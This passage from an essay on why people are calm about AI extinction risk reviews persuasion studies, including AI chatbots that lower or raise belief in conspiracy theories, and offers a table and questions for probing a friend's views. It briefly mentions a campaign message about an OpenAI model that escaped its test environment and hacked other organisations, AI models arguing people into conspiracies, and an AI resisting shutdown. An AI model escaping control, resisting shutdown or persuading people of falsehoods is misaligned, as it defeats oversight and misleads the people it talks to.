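The group also tried to change people's minds directly, by showing 500 American and Dutch people a news article or a video about the danger. Before and after, it asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction within the next century. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. However, everyone saw a warning, so there was no control group, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. In Field's study, which used a neutral article for comparison, short passages had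 no significant effect on AI experts.

At Harvard, Kestin and Soares also asked their audience how confident they were. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than it did among people who already knew the arguments. Before the event, people's estimates had no clear connection with how much they knew about the subject, but afterwards those who knew more gave lower estimates. Someone who polled them only afterwards might have concluded that knowledge had reassured people, when the talk had made the newcomers more worried.

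Campaigners have a more practical reason to test messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose members registered their reactions as they listened. The most persuasive case for safety rules, among conservatives and liberals of both sexes, began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and only after that turned to catastrophe. That order might work because present harms are easier to picture, or because listeners trust a speaker who starts with something they have already noticed. The result is useful to campaigners under either explanation, but it can't show why their listeners had been calm.

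Research on conspiracy theories provides some of the best evidence on whether arguments can shift a belief that people may want to hold. Influential psychological theories propose that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet important needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) considered the simpler possibility that nobody had given believers good enough evidence about the particular things that had convinced them.

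Some of their participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The main analyses covered 2,044 believers. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still present two months later, and it appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

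Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes mistakes in the published analysis. The paper and the analysis applied different rules for excluding participants, and a coding error put stray rows into the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, and the reduction of about 20% remained. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. *Just the facts* tested different versions of the conversation with another 1,297 people, and the effect remained in most of them.

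The result also holds for a belief that people have an obvious motive to hold. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in that belief. Those who had been surest changed most, although their confidence also had the most room to drop. Conversations that appealed to a person's values did no better than those that offered information.

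So a friend whose arguments have failed shouldn't assume that evidence can't change Tomas's mind. They may never have answered the objection that matters to him. But if a better argument did persuade him, that wouldn't prove he had been free of wishful thinking. Owen has a motive factor of ¼, yet evidence with a likelihood ratio of 40 would still move him from 10% to about 53%. It would move Ingrid to 82%. Owen's friend would be pleased with the large change and not notice that wishful thinking had made it much smaller. Owen's shift fits Kunda's view that wishes can distort beliefs only within limits.

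A change of mind also doesn't show that the new belief is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the ones that promoted conspiracies as more informative. But arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes, and telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories. Still, a chatbot that persuaded Tomas to adopt a 20% estimate might equally have persuaded Ingrid to lower hers to zero.

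Experiments of this kind also provide little evidence about what people go on to do. Wardle (2026) points out that research on using AI to correct false beliefs has relied mostly on short-term changes in attitude. A campaigner could raise everyone's estimate to Ingrid's 10% and find that they behave as she does.

### What each explanation predicts

A single reaction seldom shows why someone is unconcerned, but a series of reactions can help, because different explanations imply different patterns. The table gives the most likely response from a person who is unconcerned for only one reason.

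| Why the person is unconcerned | After a month using a strong model | After a warning from an expert they trust | On learning that friends are worried | When paid for accuracy | When offered free information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't seen current AI | Thinks much more of AI, and may start to worry | Is surprised, and may try AI again | Wonders what they have missed | Looks up the facts and revises them | Accepts if it is short |
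| Relies on experts and base rates | Changes little | Becomes more worried | Asks whether the friends know anything | Looks up what experts think | Asks who wrote it |
| Finds the arguments weak | Changes only if it bears on a disputed step | Wants the expert's reasons | Changes little | Gives the same answer | Accepts, or has already read it |
| Takes cues from others' calm | Mentions it only if others do | Waits to see how others react | Becomes more worried, or admits to it | May be franker in private | Accepts in private |
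| Wants it not to be true | Looks for mistakes | Finds fault with the expert | May resist, or follow the group | Becomes less biased, but not unbiased | Declines, or accepts and finds flaws |
| Believes it without feeling or acting | Keeps the same estimate, but may feel it more | Agrees and carries on | May start to talk or act | Gives the same answer | Accepts, and does nothing new |

Only some of these predictions have direct evidence, and the rest follow from how each explanation is supposed to work. The most useful columns are those in which one row stands out. For example, news that friends are worried should most affect someone who had relied on their calm. It would be a poor test for Tomas, because his four probabilities don't depend on what other people say.

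An expert's warning should most affect people who defer to experts, provided they already trust that expert. Sending Ruth an interview with someone she considers a salesman therefore doesn't test whether she defers to experts. Marcus' readers might take a change of mind by Marcus far more seriously than another warning from Hinton. The burst of warnings in September 2026 was a poor test of any one column because it was a natural test of several at once.

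Paying people for accuracy works only on questions whose answers can be checked, such as what AI can do now. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, that encouraging people to form an accurate opinion affected how far their support for an energy law followed their party. Thaler's participants remained biased even with money at stake. If somebody gives a more worrying answer when there is a prize, their earlier answer was probably careless or partly for show. If the answer stays the same, they may be honest, or they may have a wish too strong for a few dollars to overcome.

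Offering people free information may identify only those who realise that they would rather not know. Bronnikov's theoretical work on how motivated people choose information distinguishes those who are aware of their motives from those who aren't. Someone unaware would have no reason to refuse. Owen, for example, may gladly accept a book about AI risk, read it to the end and come away with a list of its errors. Thaler asked some participants how much they would pay for one of the messages, and they valued messages on political topics the same as messages on neutral ones, which suggests that they didn't expect their politics to distort what they learned.

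A refusal is also weak evidence that someone is avoiding the subject. Ruth's friend might think there is a 20% chance that she is avoiding it, and offer her a two-minute summary. If an avoider would decline 60% of the time, and anyone else 30% of the time because they are tired or want to talk about something else, the likelihood ratio is 2. After one refusal, the friend should raise the 20% to only 33%. A second refusal on another day would raise it to 50% if the two were independent, but after several offers Ruth may be declining to avoid the friend rather than the subject.

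### Questions for one acquaintance

Most people who wonder why a friend is calm about AI can't run an experiment, but they can ask better questions than "Aren't you worried?" It helps to begin without mentioning AI, perhaps with the Observatory's question about three events that could cause human extinction, or a vaguer one about what has been on the friend's mind lately.

A useful next question is which AI the friend last used, when, and for what. Ruth's answer, a free chatbot in 2023, would explain much of her lack of concern. Tomas' answer would show that he doesn't need a demonstration.

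Asking a friend for a probability and a date quickly separates Tomas from Ingrid. If the number is low, the next question is which step in the argument the friend finds least likely, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong about it. Tomas would point to his 5% for dangerous goals. Someone who relies on experts or past false alarms might have no opinion about the steps, but could say whose change of mind would matter to them. If the number is high, more arguments are pointless, and asking what the friend thinks anyone could usefully do will reveal more.

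To find out whether someone is unconcerned partly because other people seem calm, one can ask them what proportion of their friends they think are worried, and whether they have ever raised the subject with those friends. Someone who says that none of their friends are worried, but has never asked, may be inferring this from their silence. The questions work better in private and before the asker has revealed an opinion, because after that the person may give whatever answer seems kind.

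Wishful thinking is the hardest explanation to ask about, because people seldom notice it in themselves. If you accuse a friend of it directly, their reaction will mostly show how they take an insult. A gentler approach is to ask what they would have to change in their life if the risk were 10%. If they say "my job, and whether to have another child", they have a motive to dismiss the risk, though it may not have affected their judgement. If they say "nothing", fear of the consequences is a less likely explanation.

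It also helps to ask which way they would expect their estimate to move after a weekend of reading the best case for the other side. Somebody who is sure it would rise should raise it now, as Carlsmith did. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's opinions often drift in predictable directions as they sort themselves into like-minded groups, and that standard Bayesian models can't explain this. Someone who joins an AI company, or a campaign against one, could probably predict which way their views will move. Such a shift needn't be a sign of wishful thinking, and Dorst doubts that polarisation is mainly due to irrationality.

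One conversation can be enough to learn which AI tools someone has used, what probability they give and which step of the argument they doubt. It is much harder to learn why they hold their view, because people invent reasons on the spot, forget how they came to a view, and often have more than one reason for it. A second conversation a few months later can be more useful than a longer first one, particularly if both people wrote down their estimates and what would change them. Suppose Tomas said that an AI resisting shutdown outside a test would raise his 5% estimate. If that happened and his estimate didn't change, his friend could fairly ask why. Tomas could ask the same if years passed without any such event and his friend's estimate stayed at 50%.
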